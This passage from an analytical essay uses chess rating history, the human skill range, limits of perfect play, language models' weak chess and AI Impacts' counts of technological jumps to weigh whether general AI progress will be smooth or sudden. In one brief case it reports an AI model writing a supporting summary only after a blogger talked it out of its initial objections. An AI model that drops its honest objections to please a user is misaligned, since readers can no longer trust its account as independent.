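Horses, too, lost some jobs before others. Csorba found that the decline began with pulling large machines that needed several animals. Horses lasted longest at light work such as planting, and on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, where a farmer often couldn't afford a tractor and its implements. The point of equivalence came at different times for different jobs and farms, over decades, so the national decline was smoother than the reversal in any single job.

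### The width of the human range

Human chess players also vary widely in strength. A program takes about 15 years to go from scoring 10% of the points against one person to scoring 90%, but much longer to pass everyone. AI Impacts puts beginners at about 800 and the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's in 2014, at 2882. A program gaining 50 points a year would cross that range in 42 years, and at Thompson and colleagues' average of 37.6 it would take 55. AI Impacts' own estimate is 49 years from beginner to superhuman play.

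The start date of those 49 years is uncertain. AI Impacts takes it from a chart by Moravec that shows a program at about 800 in 1957, with no source. A chart by Coles shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, several years before any program could play a complete game. If Moravec is right, programs played at a beginner's level as soon as they could play at all. If no program reached that level until the first tournament entry in 1967, the crossing still took 39 years.

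This duration does not depend on the scale. It depends only on when programs passed the weakest players and when they passed the strongest, and both dates are the same in Elo, ExpElo or any other measure that keeps the players in the same order. Liedes's objection therefore applies to the slope of a rating chart but not to this duration.

The crossing still looks different on different scales. In ExpElo, Carlsen at his peak was about 160,000 times as strong as a beginner, and a player rated 120 Elo points below him was half as strong. On an ExpElo chart, a program that gained 50 Elo points a year would appear to stay near zero for decades, then cover the top half of the human range in 2.4 years.

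The width of the range matters because of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff. He argues that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, though people tend to think of the two as similar, because all human brains have nearly the same design. If he is right, an AI system that took a decade to get from mouse to chimpanzee might pass from ordinary person to Einstein almost overnight.

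Chess programs moved through the human range gradually, and Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found similar patterns elsewhere. Backgammon programs had taken about two decades to cross the range. Go programs had been improving gradually through it, and machine translation and automatic driving seemed to be doing the same. The exceptions were mostly easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic. Grace inferred that general AI would probably take some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research. If AI crosses the human range slowly in each of many skills, and at different times, it is unlikely to cross much faster in all of them combined.

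Her conclusion depends on why the range is so wide, and chess may exaggerate the width. Even a brilliant adult who has just learned the rules is a beginner, so the gap between 800 and 2882 reflects years of study as well as differences in ability, and Yudkowsky's argument is about ability. The range is also much narrower without casual players. AI Impacts gives 1500 as an average player's rating and 2200 as professional level. At 50 points a year, a program would take about 28 years to go from average to the human record, but about 14 from professional level.

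Machines may also spend a long time in the human range because they do some parts of a task far better than people and others far worse. For years after Deep Blue's victory, people could still exploit weaknesses in chess programs, and a person working with a program could beat either one alone. Very high and very low skills can average out to what looks like ordinary human ability, even if no single skill is near that level. Driving depends on judging distance and controlling movement, which brains evolved to do, but automatic driving also spent years between the worst human drivers and the best. This suggests that chess was not slow only because it is unnatural for people.

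Grace gives a reason why a future system might cross the human range faster. She estimated that chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled, then asked what doubling a human brain would do. Brain size varies by about 10% from person to person, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, so a doubling would add roughly two standard deviations of intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points. At that rate, going from beginner to record would take seven doublings, compared with 35 to 70 for chess programs.

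She calls the calculation very rough. Its weakest step is extrapolating from a modest correlation among people whose brains differ in size by 10% to a brain twice the normal size, which nobody has. The correlation also doesn't establish that the extra size causes the extra intelligence. Still, the calculation shows that the speed of a crossing depends on the width of the range divided by how much each doubling of resources adds.

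### How close programs are to perfect play

Any of these curves can also flatten because chess has a best possible standard of play. In every position, at least one move leads to the best result the player can force, and a player who always finds such a move cannot do better against an equally perfect opponent.

Felten used this to estimate how much room was left. Suppose Alice makes an error, meaning a move that is not optimal, on 1% of her moves, and each game lasts fifty moves a side. She then averages one error every two games, so she plays at least half her games without any. Against a perfect opponent she should break even in those games, which gives her 25% of the total points even if she loses all the others. A score of 25% limits the perfect player's lead to about 200 rating points.

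Half is a cautious figure because it assumes no game contains two errors. If her errors occur at random, about 60% of her games contain none. She then scores at least 30%, and the gap shrinks to 145 points.

Felten's limit applies only if Alice's error rate stays at 1% against a perfect opponent. A commenter on Regan (2017), *Truth From Zero?*, pointed out that mathematically perfect play is not the way to get the highest rating. In a drawn position, any move that keeps the draw is optimal, even if it makes the game easy for the opponent. A player who wanted rating points would choose the drawing moves that were hardest for Alice to answer, and would steer towards positions she misjudges. Her error rate would then be higher than in ordinary games, so the limit would no longer apply.

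Regan replied by dropping perfect play from the argument. He supposed that a top program, slightly randomised so that opponents could not prepare for its exact moves, would score at least 10% to 15% against any strategy. That would put the ceiling 300 to 380 points above the program's rating. He started from Stockfish's rating of 3226 in the Top Chess Engine Championship and got a ceiling between about 3500 and 3600. CCRL was giving ratings above 3400 at the time, which would put the ceiling at 3700 or higher. He acknowledged that a new program could refute his assumption by scoring more than 90% against the randomised one.

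An earlier version of the estimate came from the quality of moves. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, fitted a line relating players' ratings to their average error, as judged by the program Rybka 3:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

The line gives a rating of 3571 for play with no error. But it is based on players rated between 2200 and 2700, so the estimate extends it nearly 900 points past the highest-rated of them. "No error" also means only that Rybka 3 could detect none, and later programs are much stronger.

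Felten assumed a ceiling of about 3600. He put Stockfish at around 3400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, which would give AlphaZero 36% of the points against a perfect player. At 50 points a year, that left two years of growth. He forecast that chess ratings would probably flatten within a few years in both Elo and ExpElo.

Felten's forecast, which left Stockfish room to gain 200 points, now looks wrong. Stockfish 11 was 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten. According to the later release notes, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points, Stockfish 17 up to 46, Stockfish 18 (January 2026) up to 46, and Stockfish 19 up to 44. Those five figures add up to 336 points, without counting versions 12 to 15, which include the change to neural-network evaluation.

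Matches between versions of the same program exaggerate progress. They put Stockfish 13 631 points above Stockfish 3, while another measure puts the gap at 379. If the same correction applies here, the 336 points shrink to about 200. The programs would then have used up all the room for improvement that Felten allowed, even if four versions had added nothing.

Estimates of the ceiling have risen as programs have improved. Regan puts the limit somewhere between 3500 and 4000 in his course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025). He thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17 could score 25% against any opponent, which would keep every player's rating below the 3900s. This is Felten's argument with a stronger program in Alice's place. The argument limits the gap between the best program and the ceiling, so the estimated ceiling rises with the program if the assumed 25%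 stays the same. Regan's direct measurements put perfect play anywhere from about 3200 to above 5000, depending on the data and the measure of quality, and he warns that his method becomes unreliable above 3100.

The room above the best human players also varies from game to game. Versions of the same self-taught program reached ratings more than 1,500 points above the best people in Go and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but less than 700 points above them in chess. Regan attributes the difference to the frequency of draws in chess. A 1,500-point lead represents a ratio of strengths about a hundred times as large as a 700-point lead does, but it would be odd to conclude that the program was a hundred times more intelligent at Go.

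Chess ratings have kept rising partly because testers changed the starting positions. Top programs draw so often from the normal starting position that many tests use positions that favour one side, and the programs play each position twice, swapping sides. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many of these pairs of games against Stockfish 18 as it lost. The difference between them would be harder to see from the normal starting position, and the curve would look flatter.

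## How chess differs from general AI

Chess programs improved steadily for about sixty years, and some people conclude that AI as a whole will do the same. That follows only if whatever made progress in chess steady also applies to general AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks. Many differences between chess and other work are irrelevant to this. For example, it doesn't matter that a chessboard has only 64 squares unless the small board made progress steadier.

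### Rules, information and scoring

Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in an undisputed result. A programmer can change one line of code, have the old and new versions play thousands of games overnight, and keep the change if the new version scores more points. Many such small gains add up to a smooth curve of improvement. Most valuable work has no such test. A company may wait years to learn whether a strategy worked, and its managers may still disagree about why. If researchers can't easily score a task, progress on it could stall for years and then speed up once they find a way to score it.

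In 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched Game Arena, a platform on which AI models play strategic games against one another, beginning with chess. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains why the companies later added other games: "Chess is a game of perfect information. The real world is not." They added poker, in which players hide their cards, and Werewolf, in which some players hide which side they are on.

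But weather forecasters have made steady progress without full information. They measure the atmosphere only at scattered points, yet their errors have shrunk for decades as their computers improved. They can, however, score their forecasts every day against the actual weather. This suggests that quick scoring matters more for steady progress than full information does. Some of the work people want from general AI can also be scored quickly, because a computer can check whether software passes its tests or whether a formal proof is valid. Progress in those skills may resemble progress in chess more than progress in management will.

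### One agreed measure

Chess has the Elo rating, but general AI has no equivalent. Systems get separate scores for coding, translation and many other skills, and any average depends on how much weight each skill gets.

Steady improvement in separate skills, such as coding and translation, can make whole jobs possible quite suddenly, because many jobs require a long chain of steps without a serious mistake. Suppose a job has ten steps and any error spoils the result. A system that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish the job correctly 3% of the time. At 80% per step it will finish 11% of jobs, at 90% it will finish 35%, and at 99% it will finish 90%. Applying the chess analogy to each skill separately therefore removes the need for a common scale, but it doesn't show that the ability to do whole jobs will improve steadily.

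### How fast computing grew

The slope of the chess line depended on how fast people supplied chess programs with computing. At the 242 points per tenfold increase that Thompson and colleagues found, 38% more computing a year gives

242 × log10(1.38) ≈ 34 points a year

which is most of the 37.6 points a year that programs actually gained. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing used to train the most advanced models has grown roughly fivefold a year. If computing for chess had grown that fast, the same calculation would give

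242 × log10(5) ≈ 169 points a year

At 169 points a year, a program would go from a beginner's 800 to Carlsen's record of 2882 in about 12 years instead of about 60. This illustrates how much the rate of improvement depends on the supply of computing. It is not a forecast, because the 242 points relate to how many positions a program examines per second during a game, while Epoch AI's estimate is for the computing used to train a model beforehand, and nobody has shown that general ability follows the chess rule.

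Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing came with a gain of 246 Elo points in Go, almost the same as in chess. But since 1990 the computing that Go programs use has nearly doubled every year. At that rate, their ratings should have risen by about 71 points a year, twice as fast as in chess. The actual average since the 1970s is 84. The relationship is looser than in chess, since computing explains only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, but it is still good evidence that ratings can rise at quite different speeds even when the return on computing is similar.

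The chess analogy can survive faster growth in computing, but only while the growth rate stays constant. If computing grows fivefold every year, ratings still rise in a straight line, only a steeper one. Chess programmers benefited from an industry that would have made better chips without them, and Thompson and colleagues' data imply that computing power per dollar improved by about 48% a year. If that rate applied to the most advanced AI, fivefold growth in computing would require spending to grow 3.4-fold every year, or about 440-fold in five years. No company could keep that up for decades. Unless chips start to improve much faster, the growth in computing for AI will have to slow, and progress would then fall below the straight line. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow in many other fields too if computing stops getting cheaper.

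### Programs that did not build their successors

Stockfish plays chess better than anyone alive, but it can't write software. Programmers built each new version, and the previous version's stronger chess didn't make them better at programming. In terms of the growth equation, a program's capability had almost no effect on how fast chess programs improved. People who expect a sudden takeoff usually expect it to come from AI systems that do AI research. The chess record is weak evidence against this view because chess programs couldn't do the research that improved them.

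The best reply is that chess also had feedback loops, though weaker ones, and they didn't change the trend in ratings. Engineers used computers to design faster computers, which then ran the chess programs. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so each improvement in its play gave it better games to learn from, yet its final rating was close to the existing trend.

AlphaZero's self-play improved its play but not its learning method, which DeepMind's researchers had designed. A system that could also improve its learning method would have a much stronger feedback loop, but its progress would speed up only if its contributions grew faster than the remaining research got harder.

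### Skill that did not transfer

Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and other founders of AI hoped that advances in chess would lead to advances in other fields, as Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues recount in *LLM CHESS* (2025). Researchers came to call chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general. Some methods from chess succeeded elsewhere, but the programs can only play chess.

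An advance in general AI can have wider consequences than an advance in chess. If a chess program had gained 1,000 rating points overnight, nobody outside chess would have needed to prepare. A better general model may improve at coding, translation and legal research at once, so a jump of similar size would matter much more, though this breadth doesn't make a jump more likely.

DeepMind's approach to learning chess also worked for Go and shogi, which is closer to what the founders hoped for. But each version had to learn its game from scratch, and the one that became superhuman at chess gained no skill at Go.

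### Language models at chess

Language models, the general systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it possible to test the reverse, whether broad ability brings strength at chess. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people matched it against Stockfish, and it made a series of blunders and illegal moves, according to The Spectator. In 2023 the researcher Nicholas Carlini found that one OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, could beat him. GPT-4, a newer model that was better at most other things, couldn't finish a game against him without making illegal moves.

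Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average. They lost 72% by failing to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly choosing invalid actions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, won 45% and lost 24% in that way.

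A few of the best models then played a chess engine set to various levels of skill. OpenAI's o3, on a setting that limits how long it reasons, earned the highest rating. It reached 758 on chess.com's scale, slightly above the average player there. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models' strong reasoning in other fields does not fully carry over to chess.

Game Arena gives the models less help. According to Chessdom, they receive only text, have no tools, and get no check on whether their moves are legal. In 2025 o3 won the opening exhibition, a knockout tournament among eight models. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash topped all the platform's rankings. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the improvement rapid but said every model was still a weak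 amateur, according to Blockchain News' *Latest Gemini 3 Models Achieve Top Chess Leaderboard Rankings*.

Illegal moves were still a problem in July 2026. *ChessBench* (2026), a test associated with the machine-learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, gives each model a rating and a coherence score. Coherence is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. Neither share can exceed 1, so a coherence of 0.9 means that at most 10% of games included an illegal move. Three models appear in the top five on both measures:

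| Model | Elo rating | Coherence | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 0.810 | at most 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 0.890 | at most 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 0.915 | at most 8.5% |

These ratings don't show how much models have improved since o3's 758, because the two tests use different scales. Within Kolasani and colleagues' project, models clearly improved. According to its *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, most 2024 models could barely compete with the random player, but in September 2025 Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

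Language models may play chess weakly because they lose track of the board. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, by the blogger jonathan (2026), defends this view with a summary written by the AI model Claude. The summary's main evidence is that another version of Claude made legal moves 8% of the time unaided, but 73% of the time when given a list of legal moves to choose from.

The list clearly helped, but a player who only has to pick a move from a list should never make an illegal one, so losing track of the board can't explain the remaining 27%. In the table above, the model with the best coherence also has the lowest rating. Claude wrote the summary only after jonathan had persuaded it to drop its initial objections, so the summary is not an independent check on the argument.

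Queen, a system Princeton researchers released in October 2026, separates the two abilities more directly. It is a small language model with a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero inside it. The network evaluates the position, and the language model writes a move with reasons. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives a rating of 2987 for the network alone, 2697 for Queen, and 514 for the language model without the network. On its own, the language model lost all 32 of its games. These results may understate what language models can do, since this one was small and had learned to rely on the network, but they leave little doubt that nearly all of Queen's chess strength comes from the specialised chess network.

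So general ability and chess strength don't always go together. A chess engine can beat the world champion and do nothing else, and a language model can be useful for a wide range of work and still play like a weak amateur. The two abilities are somewhat related, since models with better reasoning usually did better in Kolasani and colleagues' tests. Epoch AI uses *Chess Puzzles*, a set of 100 new positions with one best move each, to test planning and spatial reasoning, although it considers the broader significance of chess low. The poor ratings don't establish a limit on how well language models could play. Developers have little commercial reason to train them for chess, and outside these tests a model could run Stockfish.

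### Little paid work at stake

Superhuman chess programs put few people out of work, because people play chess for pleasure and watch it to see other people play. Chess.com had more than 200 million members in 2025. An AI that was superhuman at programming or bookkeeping would compete with people for wages. Because chess programs had so few economic effects, we can't use the chess record to judge whether the economic effects of general AI would arrive smoothly.

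Money can also affect how fast ability improves. Spending on chess hardware fell after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, when there was less to gain from a stronger machine. A company that sells general AI can use the income from one model to buy computing for the next, which could make progress faster than it was in chess.

However, Thompson and colleagues found roughly linear gains even in fields with a lot of money at stake. Computing power grew by 51% a year for weather forecasting and by 70% at the oil company BP, compared with 38% for chess. But people don't buy computing power only for its commercial value. Computing power for Go grew by 95% a year, although a Go program earns very little and DeepMind gained mostly prestige from beating the best players.

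### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues' results outside games are the best defence of the analogy, because they suggest that the pattern is not unique to chess. Their strongest case is weather forecasting. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how conditions in each cell affect its neighbours. Halving the cells' length, width and height produces eight times as many cells, so each improvement in detail needs a large increase in computing, as deeper search does in chess.

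In records from NOAA, the American weather agency, the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing. At 51% growth a year, computing would have increased tenfold about eight times between 1972 and 2017, which implies a fall of 2.7 degrees. The error actually fell by 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 to 3.0.

Degrees are also a better unit than Elo points for this argument. Someone could object that Elo is really the logarithm of strength, and strength would be a reasonable alternative scale. Measuring forecasts by the exponential of their error is harder to justify.

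The evidence from protein folding, the task of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of components, is thinner. Each tenfold increase in computing came with 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale. But Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers and could extract computing figures for only five systems, too few to tell a straight line from a curve or a jump. Two of the five were successive versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold.

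The oil result is weaker still. At BP, a tenfold increase in computing came with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of exploratory offshore wells that found oil, while the loss of easy sites lowered that share by 14 points a year. BP's computing grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so over the whole period these estimates imply a gain of 228 points from computing and a loss of 294 from the lack of easy sites. A success rate can't rise by 228 points, and a net fall of 66 is hard to believe. Computing may still have helped, as the estimates suggest, but they are too rough to show the shape of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies but dropped all but BP because they had too little data on the others or didn't trust it.

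Even in weather forecasting, where a straight line fits well, Thompson and colleagues found that a power law also fits well. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in computing reduces the remaining three-day error by about 8%. This curve explains 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the error, while the straight line explains 94% of the variation in the error itself. These percentages are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to prefer either curve.

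The two curves differ much more in what they predict. After nine more tenfold increases in computing, which would take about fifty years at the past rate, the error in three-day forecasts would be zero according to the straight line and about 1.4 degrees according to the power law.

The safer conclusion from all five fields is that computing has diminishing returns, but very large increases in it can still produce steady gains. This pattern may not hold in most fields, because Thompson and colleagues chose fields known for heavy use of computing, and people did most of the research in all five.

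### What chess can support

The chess record shows that a new method need not bring a jump in ability, and neither must machines overtaking people. Chess programs overtook the best players and later adopted neural networks, and neither change caused a large, lasting break in the long-run trend. The record also makes it reasonable to expect steady progress in a skill if computing power grows by a constant factor, humans do the research, and they can quickly test whether a change helped. The weather results strengthen that expectation.

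We can't use the rate of progress in chess to predict the rate for general AI, because the supply of computing is different. We also can't learn from chess whether progress will accelerate once AI systems do much of the research, or how quickly a steady rise in ability would affect jobs. Anyone extending the chess trend to general AI would have to argue separately that computing will keep growing at a constant rate and that AI's help with research will not speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of the research slows it.

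## How often technologies have jumped

Chess is only one case, and estimating how often technologies jump requires many. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 21 areas of technology, from ship sizes to superconductors. Its chess study, one of the 21, found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

### Counting the years

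The group measures a jump by calculating how many years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracting the years that passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and has now reached 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. By this method, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then a century's worth in a day has not jumped.

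The researchers usually assumed that the old rate of progress followed a straight line or an exponential, and they started a new trend when two fast steps in a row suggested that the pace had changed. They called a jump "large" if it equalled at least a hundred years of progress at the old rate, and "robust" if it clearly broke an established trend rather than a line that had never fitted the data well.

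Explosives are the extreme case. The usual yardstick is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of the explosive. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, this ratio rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then took it to about 4,500. The old trend was two doublings in a thousand years, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes 11.1 doublings, so the jump was worth

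11.1 × 500 ≈ 5,600 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses less rounded data and gets about 7,000 years. Fitting a straight line to the rounded figures instead of an exponential would give three million years. We can learn little from a number this large except that the old trend was no longer useful.

Progress didn't return to its old pace afterwards. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT. That is another ten doublings in 15 years.

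The jump seems to disappear if you measure cost. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, and the average was $111,000 including development. The comparison favors TNT, because its price covers only the explosive, and AI Impacts calls the evidence weak. But nothing in the evidence suggests that nuclear weapons were a bargain in 1945. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* gives a possible reason why there may have been no jump in cost. When people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for ways to improve it, and there are usually many small improvements to find.

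### Ten large jumps

Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained at least one of a hundred years or more. In all, 63 events produced 88 jumps. Most of these came in data so sparse or uneven that the researchers didn't find them remarkable. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
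|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | over 100 |
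| Nuclear weapons | explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these jumps look less mysterious once you know the cause. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record ocean liner a few years later, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Steady improvements in speed and range didn't affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when aeroplanes could finally fly the 1,600 miles or so. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles are an even clearer example. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, and the previous record was 288 knots. Nobody could have predicted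 that jump from the record alone, but, as Grace points out, someone who had been watching rockets could have seen it coming.

Other jumps came from unusual decisions. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians, so it gave up accuracy and destructive power for a gun that could shell the city from 75 miles away. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that size was a good idea. It lost money for years, and forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

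The size of the jump made by the *Great Eastern* also depends heavily on the assumed trend. British warships had been growing in size along something like a hyperbola, the curve of singular growth, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Grace's impression is that not much happened when that date arrived. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

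The collection includes one AI trend besides chess. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and set off the current wave of AI research, did not put the error rate ten years ahead of the earlier trend. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

### From suspected jumps to a base rate

AI Impacts' sample greatly overstates how often technologies jump, so it does not show that about half of them do. The group asked the public for examples of sudden progress, offering a bounty, and collected around ninety suggestions. It then chose measures that seemed likely to show a jump. This is a sensible way to learn what causes jumps, but because of it the group describes its figures as only a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. That bound could be too low, because the researchers followed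 some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which gives any one trend about a 3% chance of such a jump over thirty years. AI Impacts has found no argument it considers convincing for expecting more of these jumps in AI than in other technologies. But AI progress can be measured in many ways. Across a hundred unrelated measures, each with that same rate, you would expect about one large jump every ten years.

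Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He read about 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard of large and robust, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, and rounded this up to about 10%.

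Sempere's guess of one third has some support. Eight of the technologies on his list were also in AI Impacts' collection, and three of those had large, robust jumps. Sempere acknowledged that this sample is tiny. He also had no data series for most of the technologies, and he suspected that his own interest in jumps made him see too many. A technology also has to be fairly important to get onto Wikipedia's list.

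For the technologies that did jump, he counted the years from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. Excluding printing, the average wait before a jump was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance a year. Multiplying this by the 10% of technologies that jump at all gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The match is partly luck. AI Impacts' average includes some trends that run for thousands of years with hardly any data, which lowers its rate, but it also chose trends that it suspected contained jumps, which raises the rate.

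### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go is the closest comparison to chess, but it isn't among AI Impacts' 21 cases. Like chess, it is a two-player board game with nothing hidden, but after one move by each side it has more than 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go.

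Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and by 1987 programs could beat human beginners, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Programs passed the best players in 2017, so they took more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill, compared with about 49 in chess. Over that whole period, progress in Go looks gradual too.

The argument about computer Go concerns its progress from 2015 to 2017. In 2015 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined neural networks with search, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol, whom many consider the best player ever, 4–1 in 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. That October DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. Goodhill (2017) reports that after three days of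 training it beat an earlier AlphaGo 100–0, with less computing power.

The 2015 version of AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. Go programs had gained 84 points a year on average, so the lead was equal to nearly 13 years of progress. The estimate is shaky because, when a program almost never loses, one more or one fewer loss changes its rating a lot. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie, which corresponds to another 363 points, or just over four years of progress in five months. Matches between related programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength, as they did with Stockfish, but both results were well above the trend.

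The best case against calling this a jump is *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published the day before the match with Lee Sedol. He argued that DeepMind had changed several things at once. Earlier Go programs ran on a few dozen processors at most, or in one case 64 graphics chips, and often had one or two authors. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, and its largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. On the smallest machine DeepMind tested, it would have been only slightly better than the leading programs. More hardware alone raised its rating from about 2200 to well over 3000.

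Rival programs were improving quickly too. Facebook's had risen by two or three amateur ranks within a few months, and a new version of another program, Zen, briefly ranked higher still, reportedly because it had adopted neural networks. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading programs, had expected to wait another decade for superhuman play, but in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted it in four years, which was off by about a year. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early judging by the published results, but that after adjusting for hardware, data and effort, it wasn't clear whether it was early at all.

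Adjusting for hardware is fair if you want to know how good DeepMind's ideas were, but not if you want to know whether the rest of the world would get any warning, because the rest of the world had to deal with the program DeepMind actually built. The result was surprising even though most of AlphaGo's components had appeared in public papers years before DeepMind, a well-funded laboratory, put them together.

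Thompson and colleagues' data make the question harder to settle. They found an average gain of 246 points for ten times the computing, but individual Go programs were typically about 400 points above or below the trend line, compared with 180 in chess. It was therefore ordinary for a Go program to be nearly five years ahead of the trend or behind it.

Christiano has a different reason for not worrying much about AlphaGo. Few people had invested in computer Go, so the first serious effort found plenty of easy improvements. If he's right, AlphaGo is an example of what happens when a neglected field gets its first serious investment, and general AI is no longer neglected. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the dispute, also asks whether progress in Go would have jumped if there had been an economic incentive to play it well. It says the economist Robin Hanson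 would probably accept the jump but deny that it matters, because Go is one narrow skill, while running a city or a country takes many.

### Smoothness found afterwards

Some critics think this exercise is close to worthless. If you look only at Elo ratings, only in Go, only inside DeepMind's London office, and only from 2014 to 2018, you will probably get a smooth line. With enough digging, you could find one for almost any event. Coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve. European ships grew steadily for centuries, but the Aztecs encountered them all at once. The critics would rather ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it.

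Sempere replied that he hadn't done any such digging. Radar went through successively better versions during the Second World War, and he still counted it as a jump because they came so quickly. If he had smoothed some jumps away, that would mean jumps are more common than his 24%, not that they are meaningless. AI Impacts has the opposite bias, toward finding more jumps, because it went looking for measures that jump.

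People can also create jumps by choosing what to measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took over a week to carry a message of any length. The telegraph was 2,085 years' worth of progress for a 140-character message, but the ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

So a smooth curve is only reassuring if people outside the project could have seen it in advance and had reason to think it mattered. The speed and range of aeroplanes meet both conditions. Yamashita's forecast mostly meets them, because he made it from public results four years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, but DeepMind's internal ratings do not.

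### Doublings of world output

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff avoids some of this trouble because he chose the measure in advance. Kokotajlo checked it against estimates of past world output and found two cases in which output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years or less.

Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign that it had ever before doubled in 24,000 years or less. At the pace just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. Output doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, and no earlier doubling had taken as little as 4,000 years. The doubling in the three centuries after AD 1300, which followed a long decline, was nearly a third case, but an earlier doubling disqualified it.

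The industrial revolution isn't on the list. It was a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, so a fast one would be the first in about five thousand years. Poor data weakens this evidence. Nobody measured world output in 4000 BC, some estimates for that era are spaced thousands of years apart, and the spreadsheet behind the study was "temporarily wrong", according to a note from May 2020.

### Which histories count

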